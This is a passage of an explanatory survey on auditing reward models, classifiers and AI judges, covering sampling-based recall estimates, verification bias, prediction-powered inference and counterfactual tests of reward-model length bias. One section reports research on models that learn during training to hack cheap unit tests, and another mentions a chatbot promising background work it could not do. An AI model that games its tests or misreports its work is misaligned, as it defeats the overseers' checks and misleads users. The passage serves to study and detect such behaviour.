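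Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that the effect of a reward model's error depends on what the model being trained already tends to write. Their theory covers policy-gradient training, the usual method, which makes answers more likely when they score above the model's current average. If the reward model overrates an answer that the trained model almost never writes, a limited amount of training barely changes how often it appears. Underrating mediocre answers can even help, because when the model writes them much more often than excellent ones, accurate scores can first make the mediocre answers more common and stall progress for a long time.

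An auditor who lists the highest-scoring answers may therefore find errors that hardly affect training. These errors matter more for best-of-N with a large N, because a system that draws thousands of answers will occasionally draw a rare, wrongly scored one and return it if it has the highest score.

### Which answers to check during training

Training can also teach a model to exploit a cheap test, such as a few unit tests for a program. A *hack* here is an answer that passes the cheap test but fails a stricter, more expensive one. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to send to the strict test when there is only enough money to check some of them.

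The training used GRPO, a common method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average. Each passing answer gets a stronger push when fewer others pass. In a group of 16, the push is 3.75 for a single passing answer, 1.68 for each of four and 0.56 for each of twelve. A hack that passes therefore influences the model most when almost every other answer fails.

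Li and colleagues' method checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until it has used up a budget set as a share of all passing answers. When the strict test catches a hack, the method gives it a lower reward than a failure. If a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, a caught hack earns −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. If a caught hack earned 0.5 instead, all rewards would be equal in a group where every passing answer is a hack, and training would neither encourage nor discourage hacking.

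The experiment used LeetCode programming problems and started from a model that hacked in about 24% of its answers. The budget covered a third of the passing answers, and each method had three runs of 40 training steps.

| Answers checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near 0% |
| Random groups | 36% to 52% |
| Random single answers | 46% to 56% |
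| None (one run) | 53% |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many strict tests as either random method, because fewer answers passed the less strict test once hacking had stopped. This method needed the low reward for hacks to work. When hacks received the same reward as failures, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46%, no better than checking eight random groups. Hacking stopped when the method checked 20% of passing answers but stayed above 40% when it checked only 10%.

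Random checks can also work if each correction is made larger to account for the unchecked answers, as in the reweighting used for images. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, this reduced hacking to below 1%. But the trained models' success rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with Li and colleagues' method. Checking every passing answer gave results within about two points of their method, so the loss seems to come from the randomness of applying a few very large corrections.

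The experiments used small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and short training runs that began after hacking had appeared. They also treated the strict test as reliable. If that test also misses some failures, the same training could make a model produce more of them.

The answers most useful to check for training give a poor estimate of how common hacking is. In the first five steps, when the models were still similar, 55% to 63% of the answers that Li and colleagues' method chose for checking were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups.

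## Estimating what a deployed classifier gets wrong, including what it misses

An auditor of a deployed classifier usually wants to know how many of its flags are wrong and how many items with the target property it misses. The auditor can estimate how many flags are wrong from a random sample of them, but can't estimate the number of missed items from any sample of flags, however large, because missed items are never flagged.

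Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of a million items as having some property, and 4,500 of the flags are right. Recall is 100% if none of the other 995,000 items has the property, and below 0.5% if all of them do. The flagged items look the same in both cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, in general, labels from inside the selected set can't put any useful limit on what the selection missed, so the auditor has to label some unflagged items.

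### Two misses in a thousand

Suppose the auditor labels 200 random flags and finds that 180 are right, then labels 1,000 random unflagged items and finds 2 misses. Precision is about 90%, so about 4,500 of the 5,000 flags are right. Two misses in 1,000 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 995,000 is 1,990, so

$$\text{recall}\approx\frac{4500}{4500+1990}\approx 69\%$$

This estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for a count of 2 in 1,000 runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, or between about 240 and 7,200 misses in the whole collection. Recall could therefore be from about 39% to 95%. The uncertainty in precision, which could be 85% or 94%, hardly matters by comparison.

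A single item can change the result a great deal:

| Misses found in 1,000 | Estimated misses in total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 995 | 82% |
| 2 | 1,990 | 69% |
| 3 | 2,985 | 60% |
| 4 | 3,980 | 53% |

If 0.2% of unflagged items are misses, about one auditor in seven who labels 1,000 of them would find no misses and might report perfect recall. Finding no misses in that sample shows only, with 95% confidence, that there are fewer than about 3,000 misses in total and that recall is at least 60%. Labelling 10,000 unflagged items and finding 20 misses would narrow the interval for recall to between 59% and 79%, which is still wide for so much labelling.

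Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the need for so many labels is hard to avoid. To guarantee fewer than m misses among N₀ unflagged items, an auditor needs on the order of N₀/m labels. With simple random sampling, 95% confidence requires about 3N₀/m labels that reveal no misses. Guaranteeing 90% recall here means ruling out more than 500 misses, which would take about 6,000 such labels. No other method can do much better without assumptions about where the misses are, even if it labels every flagged item and uses earlier labels to choose each new one. The guarantee also requires the auditor to choose the classifier and its threshold before looking at the labels. An auditor who lowered the threshold just enough to catch the two misses could not then use the absence of misses in that sample to support the guarantee.

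### Discarded documents

Lawyers met this problem when they began using software to choose which documents to read for a lawsuit. They often check the choice with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software set aside to estimate *elusion*, the share of those documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and this led to an odd fixation on that number in the field. One rule ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant document found.

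A margin of 2 points is of little use when relevant documents are rare. In the worked case, 2% of the unflagged items is 19,900, more than four times the number of correct flags. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who quote such a margin are really stating a sample size. The margin describes the worst case, in which about half of the documents are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 unflagged items from the worked case contained no misses, the auditor could be 95% confident that the classifier missed fewer than about 1,250 items in total and that its recall was at least 78%.

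Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall, either. At an elusion of 0.2%, recall is 69% when the classifier has found 4,500 relevant items, but about 96% when it has found 45,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of a collection is relevant, an audit showing that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection guarantees a recall of only 50%.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* also points out that recall covers the entire collection, whatever methods the reviewers used. If a keyword search removed some documents before the classifier scored the rest, the sample has to draw from those too. Similarly, if a moderation system skips posts in some languages, the sample has to include skipped posts.

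### Patients who test negative

In medicine, recall is called *sensitivity*. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose screening test was normal, so they check most positive results and few negative ones. Calculating sensitivity from only the checked results overestimates it, an error called *verification bias*.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if those patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the patients with abnormal scans and 50 of those with normal scans have cancer. Sensitivity is then 67 out of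 117, or 57%.

*Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real study that closely resembles the worked case. The researchers screened 5,026 students for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, using a manual examination and an AI system that scans the back. They X-rayed all 185 students who tested positive and confirmed scoliosis in 160. They also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 who tested negative and found 2 cases. Counting only the cases found, the sensitivity would be 160 out of 162, or 98.8%. But each of the 300 students represents about 16 who tested negative, so the 2 missed cases represent about 32, and the corrected sensitivity is 83.2%. Because that correction rests on only 2 cases, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 58% to 98%.

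The correction was even larger in a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, where it lowered sensitivity from 78.8% to 55.6% in an exploratory analysis. Precision stayed at 23.7% because it doesn't depend on the people who test negative.

Cronin and Vickers are mainly concerned that corrected figures depend on very few misses. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a published study of a test for human papillomavirus. The study found no misses, so it reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one miss would have lowered this to 70%. The estimate from a heart study with 32 misses was much steadier. It was 65%, and would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. An auditor should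 therefore plan around how many misses the audit will find, and a few dozen is a sensible target.

The correction also assumes that the negatives someone checked are typical of those nobody checked. For this reason, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend checking a random share of negatives. In their data from a prostate cancer study, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and he had it because another computer system had spotted something suspicious. He is not a representative sample of the other 220 men, and no formula can correct for that.

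Checking positives and negatives by different methods also biases the estimates. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. The same would happen in a classifier audit if an expert reviewed the flagged items but the unflagged ones got only a quick look. Some false negatives would be overlooked, and each one would raise the estimated recall.

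AI screening studies still have this problem. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had used a cancer registry to follow up women who tested negative.

### Sampling by score

An auditor can find more misses with the same number of labels by using the classifier's scores. Most misses of a reasonably good classifier score just below the threshold, so it makes sense to label more items there. Stratified sampling, which *DECODE* used on feature activations, works here too. Suppose the auditor samples at random from each of three groups of unflagged items in the worked case:

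| Scores | Items | Labels | Items per label | Misses found on average | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 15,000 | 300 | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Middle | 180,000 | 300 | 600 | 0.6 | 360 |
| Bottom | 800,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.065 | 130 |

Each miss has to count for as many items as its label represents. If group h has N_h items and the auditor finds k_h misses among n_h labels, the estimated total is

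$$\hat M=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,k_h$$

The weighted estimate averages 1,990 misses, which is the correct total. Without the weights, finding about 31 misses in 1,000 labels would lead to an estimate of 30,500 misses and a recall of 13%.

The gain is in precision of the estimate. If p_h is the true share of misses in each group, the standard deviation of the estimated total is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{N_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

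Here it is about 740, compared with 1,410 for 1,000 labels drawn at random from all the unflagged items. Random sampling would need about 3,600 labels to reach 740. The ideal split of labels (about 200, 350 and 450) would only reduce the figure to 720, so a rough guess at the split is good enough.

Stratifying reduces the typical error, but it also raises the upper limit on how many misses could remain undetected. If the auditor labels 400 items from the lowest-scoring group and finds no misses, that group could still contain up to about 6,000. A random sample of 1,000 items with no misses would put the limit for the entire collection at about 3,000. The difference matters most when a classifier fails to recognise some kind of item altogether, such as threats written in slang, because those items may score close to zero.

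Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, used stratified sampling at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The bank has notes from about 22,000 interviews with businesses and other organisations, and uses a language model to find paragraphs about particular topics. Only about 7% of paragraphs score above 0.9 for wages, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 of them. The researchers instead divided the scores into ten ranges and took 60 paragraphs from each.

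They tested this design on 400,000 simulated items, drawing 1,000 samples of 600 each way. The standard deviation of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 to 0.014, which is the improvement that random sampling would get from six times as many labels. For precision it fell only from 0.045 to 0.036. (The paper's table labels these numbers as variances, but a recall of 0.95 measured on 42 items has a standard deviation of 0.034, so they must be standard deviations.)

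On the real notes, the language model had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.73 for paragraphs about wages or labour, judged against the consensus of three experts. A simple keyword list had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.97. Someone who read only the flagged paragraphs would have preferred the language model without knowing that it missed about a quarter of the relevant paragraphs.

The paper describes the weighted F1 score as an average of the scores for the ten groups. Following this description literally would give the wrong result, because a group wholly below the threshold contains no flags and so has a recall of zero. The auditor should instead add up the weighted counts of hits, misses and false flags, then calculate recall and precision from the totals.

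### Combining groups with importance sampling

Stratified sampling gives every item in a group the same chance of being drawn. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine it with importance sampling, which the image studies used to choose pictures. They divide the items into groups, for example by predicted class, and label items from each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, they favor items that the classifier probably got wrong, based on a measure such as its uncertainty, and then correct the estimate for the unequal chances of selection.

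The table covers simulated audits on six datasets whose true labels were already known. It shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with random sampling. A value of 9 means that random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to reach the same error.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Groups only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
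| Private company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest where errors were rarest, which is where auditors most need them. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups made it better than random. On a sixth dataset, a smaller set of digits, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone, scoring 2.20 against 3.44 with 80 labels. Methods that adjust the sampling as labels come in did better still on MNIST, at 10.31, but they need labels to arrive in stages.

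These gains may be somewhat smaller in a new audit. The researchers tried several settings for how strongly to favor likely errors, and their main results use different settings for different datasets. An auditor with no labels yet can't know which setting will work best. The study also estimates the overall error rate, which counts false flags and misses equally. An auditor interested in recall would have to aim the sampling at misses.

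### Paying people to find confident errors

Sampling the items a classifier is unsure about tends to find near misses, but it is a poor way to find items the classifier confidently gets wrong. Random sampling is hardly better. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that the classifier missed, and would also come across about 1,000 pages that it wrongly flagged.

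The researchers therefore paid online workers to find pages that would fool the classifier. Workers earned 1 cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for an error, with higher pay for errors the classifier had made more confidently. In an early version, most workers submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then made the search for missed hate speech a separate task.

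They compared the results with a stratified sample that took equal numbers of pages from equal ranges of the classifier's confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' pages were errors, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless. The errors that workers found also had something in common, since a new model could learn to tell the missed pages from the falsely flagged ones. That model did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error.

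The 27% is the workers' success rate and doesn't measure how often the classifier fails. Better pay or cleverer workers would raise it without any change in the classifier. The 9% isn't the classifier's error rate either, but the researchers could weight the results to get one because they know each sampled page's chance of selection. The workers' results can't be weighted this way because nobody knows the chance that a worker will think of a particular page. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a successful search for attacks on a chatbot shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is, and that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% would take about 10 million random trials.

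These finds can still improve the next estimate. If workers discover that a classifier misses hate speech about people with dwarfism, the auditor can group all the unflagged pages that mention dwarfism and label a random sample of them. A few hundred labels would show how common that kind of miss is. The auditor would still need to sample the unflagged pages outside the group.

### Conversations in which the user gets upset

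An auditor can also look where users seem unhappy. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with *AI judges*, language models that grade or label other models' output. The judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens and check whether the chatbot did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. One user lost data after running a macro that deleted entire rows. Another waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but couldn't.

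Searching where violations are twice as common is more efficient, but the ratio doesn't give either rate, and most violations may be elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations are twice as common in these as in the rest. Those conversations would then contain only 18% of all violations. Many of the others might involve users who were pleased with a wrong answer. The ratio could also be too high if a judge takes a user's complaint as evidence that the chatbot did something wrong. Removing the user's reactions before judges assess the chatbot's replies would test this, but it would also hide some real errors that only the reactions expose.

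OpenAI tested the judges on a set of conversations designed to contain problems more often than normal traffic does. This is a sensible way to compare judges, but their precision will be lower in production, where problems are rarer.

### Correcting an AI judge's labels

AI judges are cheap enough to label samples that would be too expensive for people to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. The system is more likely to sample content with more views or a higher risk score. A language model labels the sample, and the system reweights the results to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks a policy. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone.

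As in screening for a rare disease, false positives can outnumber real cases. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content, about half of its positives are wrong. Write q for the share that the judge marks, r for its recall and f for its false positive rate. The true share is then

$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If the judge's recall were 90%, the measured share in this example would be 0.19%, and the formula would correct it to the true 0.1%. But if the auditor had estimated the false positive rate f at 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 0.044%. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about 10% requires human labels for about 100,000 harmless items. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure, but apply the formula when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share or when the judge's errors could be mistaken for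 a real trend.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge without estimating r and f separately. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small random one, and the auditor subtracts the judge's average error on the small sample from its result on the large one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

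where p̂ is the share of the large sample that the judge marks, Ŷ is the judge's label for an item and Y is the human label.

Suppose the judge reads all 5,000 flags in the worked case and approves 92%. On the 200 flags that people also labelled, the judge approves 186 and people approve 180, so the judge's approval rate is 3 points too high. Subtracting this from 92% gives a corrected precision of 89%. If the judge and the people disagree on 8 of the 200 flags, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. Matching that without the judge would take about 460 human labels. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the people labelled a random sample of the same items.

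### When the correction fails

The same approach can make the estimate less precise for unflagged items, where the auditor most needs help. In the worked case, 0.2% of unflagged items are misses. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the misses and wrongly marks 0.3% of the other items as misses. It is then right on 99.7% of items, but its errors are still more common than the misses. Even if it labels so many items that its own sampling error becomes negligible, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate is about 30% larger than with the human labels alone. If the judge wrongly marked only 0.05% of the other items, the standard deviation would be about a third smaller than with the human labels alone.

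*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports failures of this kind. With a deliberately weak model of deforestation, the method required 40 human labels to reach a conclusion that required 35 without the model. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled items, it required 869 labels, compared with 652 without the model.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are unreliable. In large samples it is never worse than using human labels alone. But it estimates the weight from the same human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that with few of them it can do worse. To avoid this with normally distributed data, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels must be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where n is the number of human labels. This is 0.28 with 15 labels and 0.1 with 102. *How to Run Statistics over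 LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human labels. That is far too few for misses as rare as 0.2%, since there is a 97% chance that all 15 labels would be negative.

Reusing an old calibration can be worse than not correcting at all. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges that mark exam answers as right or wrong. The formula above divides by r − f, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate, so a small difference magnifies any error in the calibration. On biology questions, one judge's difference was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In Fiedler's case study, using one model's calibration for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

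A judge calibrated on flagged items may behave differently on unflagged ones, and a new version of the classifier may make mistakes that the judge is less likely to catch. Unflagged items and each new version therefore need their own randomly sampled human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human labels for the kinds of item where the judge is least reliable. This works because the auditor sets each item's chance of selection in advance and can weight the labels accordingly.

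## Testing whether a pattern in the scores is a cause

A labeller may find that nearly all of a reward model's highest-scoring answers are long. The model may reward length itself, or it may reward correct answers, which tend to be longer because explaining something properly takes more words. More careful labelling won't show which explanation is right.

Average scores can't show whether length itself raises an answer's score. Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct. A reward model that gives 1 point to every correct answer, regardless of length, will score long answers 0.3 points higher on average. A second model that gives 0.3 points to every long answer, regardless of correctness, will produce the same gap. To tell the models apart, an auditor can add empty sentences to a short answer until it counts as long, which will raise its score by 0.3 only under the second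 model.

### Signs of a length preference

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split a benchmark's answer pairs by whether the better answer was also the longer one. They measured how often two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, scored the better answer higher.

| | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
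| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX, minus 1 point per 1,000 characters | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| FsfairX, format-related neurons held constant | 95.3% | 78.0% |

FsfairX does much worse on pairs where the better answer is shorter. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because GRM does equally well on both groups of pairs. The length penalty also raised FsfairX's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 86.7% to 89.7%, which suggests that the model had been giving length too much weight.

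The last row of the table shows that the same confusion can arise inside a network. The researchers found neurons whose activations rose or fell with length, bold type, exclamation marks and two other format properties, and replaced those activations with their typical values. This hardly changed the gap. The neurons that track length may not be the ones through which length affects the score, or the researchers may have changed too few neurons (about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million).

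The opening example is a question about why leaves change colour. FsfairX scored a long answer with bold type and an invented "autumn hormone" higher than a short, correct one. The gap was only 0.016 points, which gives the long answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The model therefore rated a true answer and a false one almost equally, and the example can't show whether length, bold type or something else raised the false answer's score.

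### Changing one property at a time

A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of an item that differ only in the property under test. To test length, an auditor lengthens a short answer without adding content, shortens a long answer without losing content, and scores both versions of each. If the model rewards length, lengthening should raise the score and shortening should lower it.

The second direction helps to separate the effect of length from the effect of editing. A language model that rewrites an answer may leave an awkward phrase behind, or improve the grammar. Suppose that length is worth t points and that any edit changes the score by a further e points. Then

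$$\Delta_{\text{lengthen}}=t+e,\qquad \Delta_{\text{shorten}}=-t+e$$

and so

$$t=\tfrac12\left(\Delta_{\text{lengthen}}-\Delta_{\text{shorten}}\right)$$

If lengthening raises the score by 0.2 and shortening lowers it by 0.8, the change in length moves the score by 0.5 points and editing itself lowers it by 0.3. An auditor who made only one kind of edit would have estimated the effect of length as 0.2 from lengthening or 0.8 from shortening. The calculation assumes that both kinds of edit have the same side effects, which is often doubtful.

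The auditor also has to decide how to lengthen an answer. Padding makes an answer slightly worse, so a reward model that scored only quality should give it a lower score. A higher score is therefore strong evidence of a length preference, but a lower one could just mean that the model penalizes padding. Adding examples or details instead may improve the answer, in which case a higher score is only weak evidence of a length preference.

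### From 625 candidate shortcuts to nine

Before testing a pattern, someone has to suspect it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search and the test for two text classifiers, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They trained the classifiers to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has four stages:

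1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. Each comes with a line of code that checks whether an example has the pattern. This produced 625 candidates.
2. The researchers' software merges duplicates and repairs or discards faulty code, which left 172 patterns.
3. Statistical tests keep patterns that go with a particular label, provided that the link also holds in the 30% of examples set aside for checking. The ten highest-ranked patterns went on to the last stage.
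4. GPT-4o edits each pattern out of examples that have it, while trying to preserve the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without being told what it should be.

A pattern counts as a cause if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. In the table, an odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times as high when the pattern is present.

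| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop for BERT (points) | Passed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" first, then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

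The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. That principle is right, but this result is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 different examples, and the average drop was nearly as large as the drop for negation, which had 421. With more examples, the drop might have been significant.

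The three patterns that BERT uses and RoBERTa doesn't are better evidence. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so the associations were identical, and only the edits showed that the classifiers treat these patterns differently.

In a second test, on film reviews, none of 13 patterns passed. Words such as "superb" correlated strongly with positive reviews, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. The edited reviews still expressed the reviewer's opinion, and BERT could recognise it from the remaining text. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, though it may still respond to words of praise.

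Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first three stages to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse chatbot answers. In its section on staying focused, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the worse ones (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety section, apologetic answers tended to be the better ones (odds ratio 25.5). In the mathematics section, answers containing "let me help you solve this step by step" tended to be the better ones (odds ratio 22.7).

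The paper describes these patterns as known reward-model biases, but no reward model scored any answers in this part of the study. The patterns describe the benchmark's answers and labels. A reward model could favor long answers even though the focus section marks them down. Apologising may be the right response to an unsafe request. To test whether a particular reward model relies on any of these patterns, one would need to edit the answers and score them again with that model.

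### Reasons that survive edits in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to read two answers to the same prompt and suggest reasons why a given reward model scored one higher. Each reason is a small, editable behavior, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". A second language model edits the answers to test each reason. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. The first model learns from which of its reasons pass this test.

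After training, 38% to 48% of the suggested reasons passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. GPT-4o's untrained suggestions passed 35% to 38% of the time.

A reason passes if both scores move in the right direction, by any amount. If a worthless reason had an even chance on each score, a quarter of such reasons would pass. With an overall pass rate of 45%, up to about 40% of the reasons that passed could then be flukes. Testing each reason on many answers would remove most of these.

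To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 preference pairs per reward model and kept a reason only if it passed both edits and the reward model ranked the two answers differently than people did. The second condition is needed because good causes can pass both edits too. Correctness, for example, would pass them in any decent reward model.

A language model then grouped the remaining reasons. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six patterns, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. These patterns may rest on very few pairs, since only 12 or 13 of the 50 would be left if the reward model's scores matched people's choices on three quarters of them. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the reason is a bias, because a reward model may correctly reward a clear explanation in an answer that people rejected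 for another fault.

The researchers also tested the suspected patterns by retraining. They added the patterns to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring these answers below the preferred ones. On a benchmark of such weaknesses, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the patterns account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. The other two reward models gained 3.1 and 0.4 points more from the patterns than from ordinary data.

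### Twenty-six reward models under ten changes

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from a fixed list of changes instead of suggested reasons. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five change the answers, for example by using synonyms or translation. For each pair of answers in a benchmark, it used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the reward model's probability for the better answer before and after the change. If the model is reliable, this probability shouldn't fall much.

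They tested the average fall with a *permutation test*. If a change has no systematic effect, a fall of any size is as likely as a rise of the same size. The test repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen individual changes and counts how often the new average is at least as extreme as the real one. If this never happens in 999 random reversals, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. They also report an effect size, the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, because a large enough sample can make even a trivial fall statistically significant.

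On ordinary chat, 22 of the 26 reward models had a significant fall for at least one change, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 21). These are the counts for six of the ten changes:

| Change | Models with a significant fall |
|---|---|
| Answers translated | 22 |
| Synonyms in answers | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link in prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors in prompt | 11 |
| Answers given headings and other structure | 9 |
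| Answers made longer and more detailed | 4 |

Of the 260 combinations of model and change, 107 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance if no change had any effect.

Length could often affect scores despite its low count. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the test detects a length preference only if lengthening raises the worse answer's score more than the better one's. FsfairX passed the length test with an effect size of −0.07, even though Shinoda and colleagues found that its accuracy depended heavily on which answer was longer. An auditor can measure how much length affects a score by lengthening one answer at a time.

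Zang and colleagues also checked whether the falls matter for training. They used each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train one chatbot on normal data and another on data with these kinds of changes. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the second chatbot did compared with the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all 26.

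### When an edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to these tests is that a real edit never changes only one property. A translation may lose a shade of meaning, and a synonym may be less accurate than the original word. A fall in the reward model's confidence may then be justified because the edit made the answer worse.

An edit meant to test one feature can easily change another, as an example from *RewardExplainer* shows. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that start with a direct answer. The lower-scoring response was muddled and seemed to suggest that cattle have wings. The editor added a first sentence stating that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose by 2.7 points. This made the response more direct, but also more clearly correct. To test the reverse change, the editor moved the statement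 that cattle cannot fly from the beginning to the end, and the score fell by 1.3. The second edit kept the response correct, so 1.3 is probably the better estimate of the effect of directness.

One remedy is to keep edits small. He and colleagues had a language model find up to five short phrases in each answer that showed the behavior, and GPT-5-mini then used those phrases to remove it. GPT-5-mini also rated its own edits on a scale from 1 to 10, giving removals an average of 9.3 with the phrases and 8.0 without them. GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings, but it comes from the same company and may miss the same faults.

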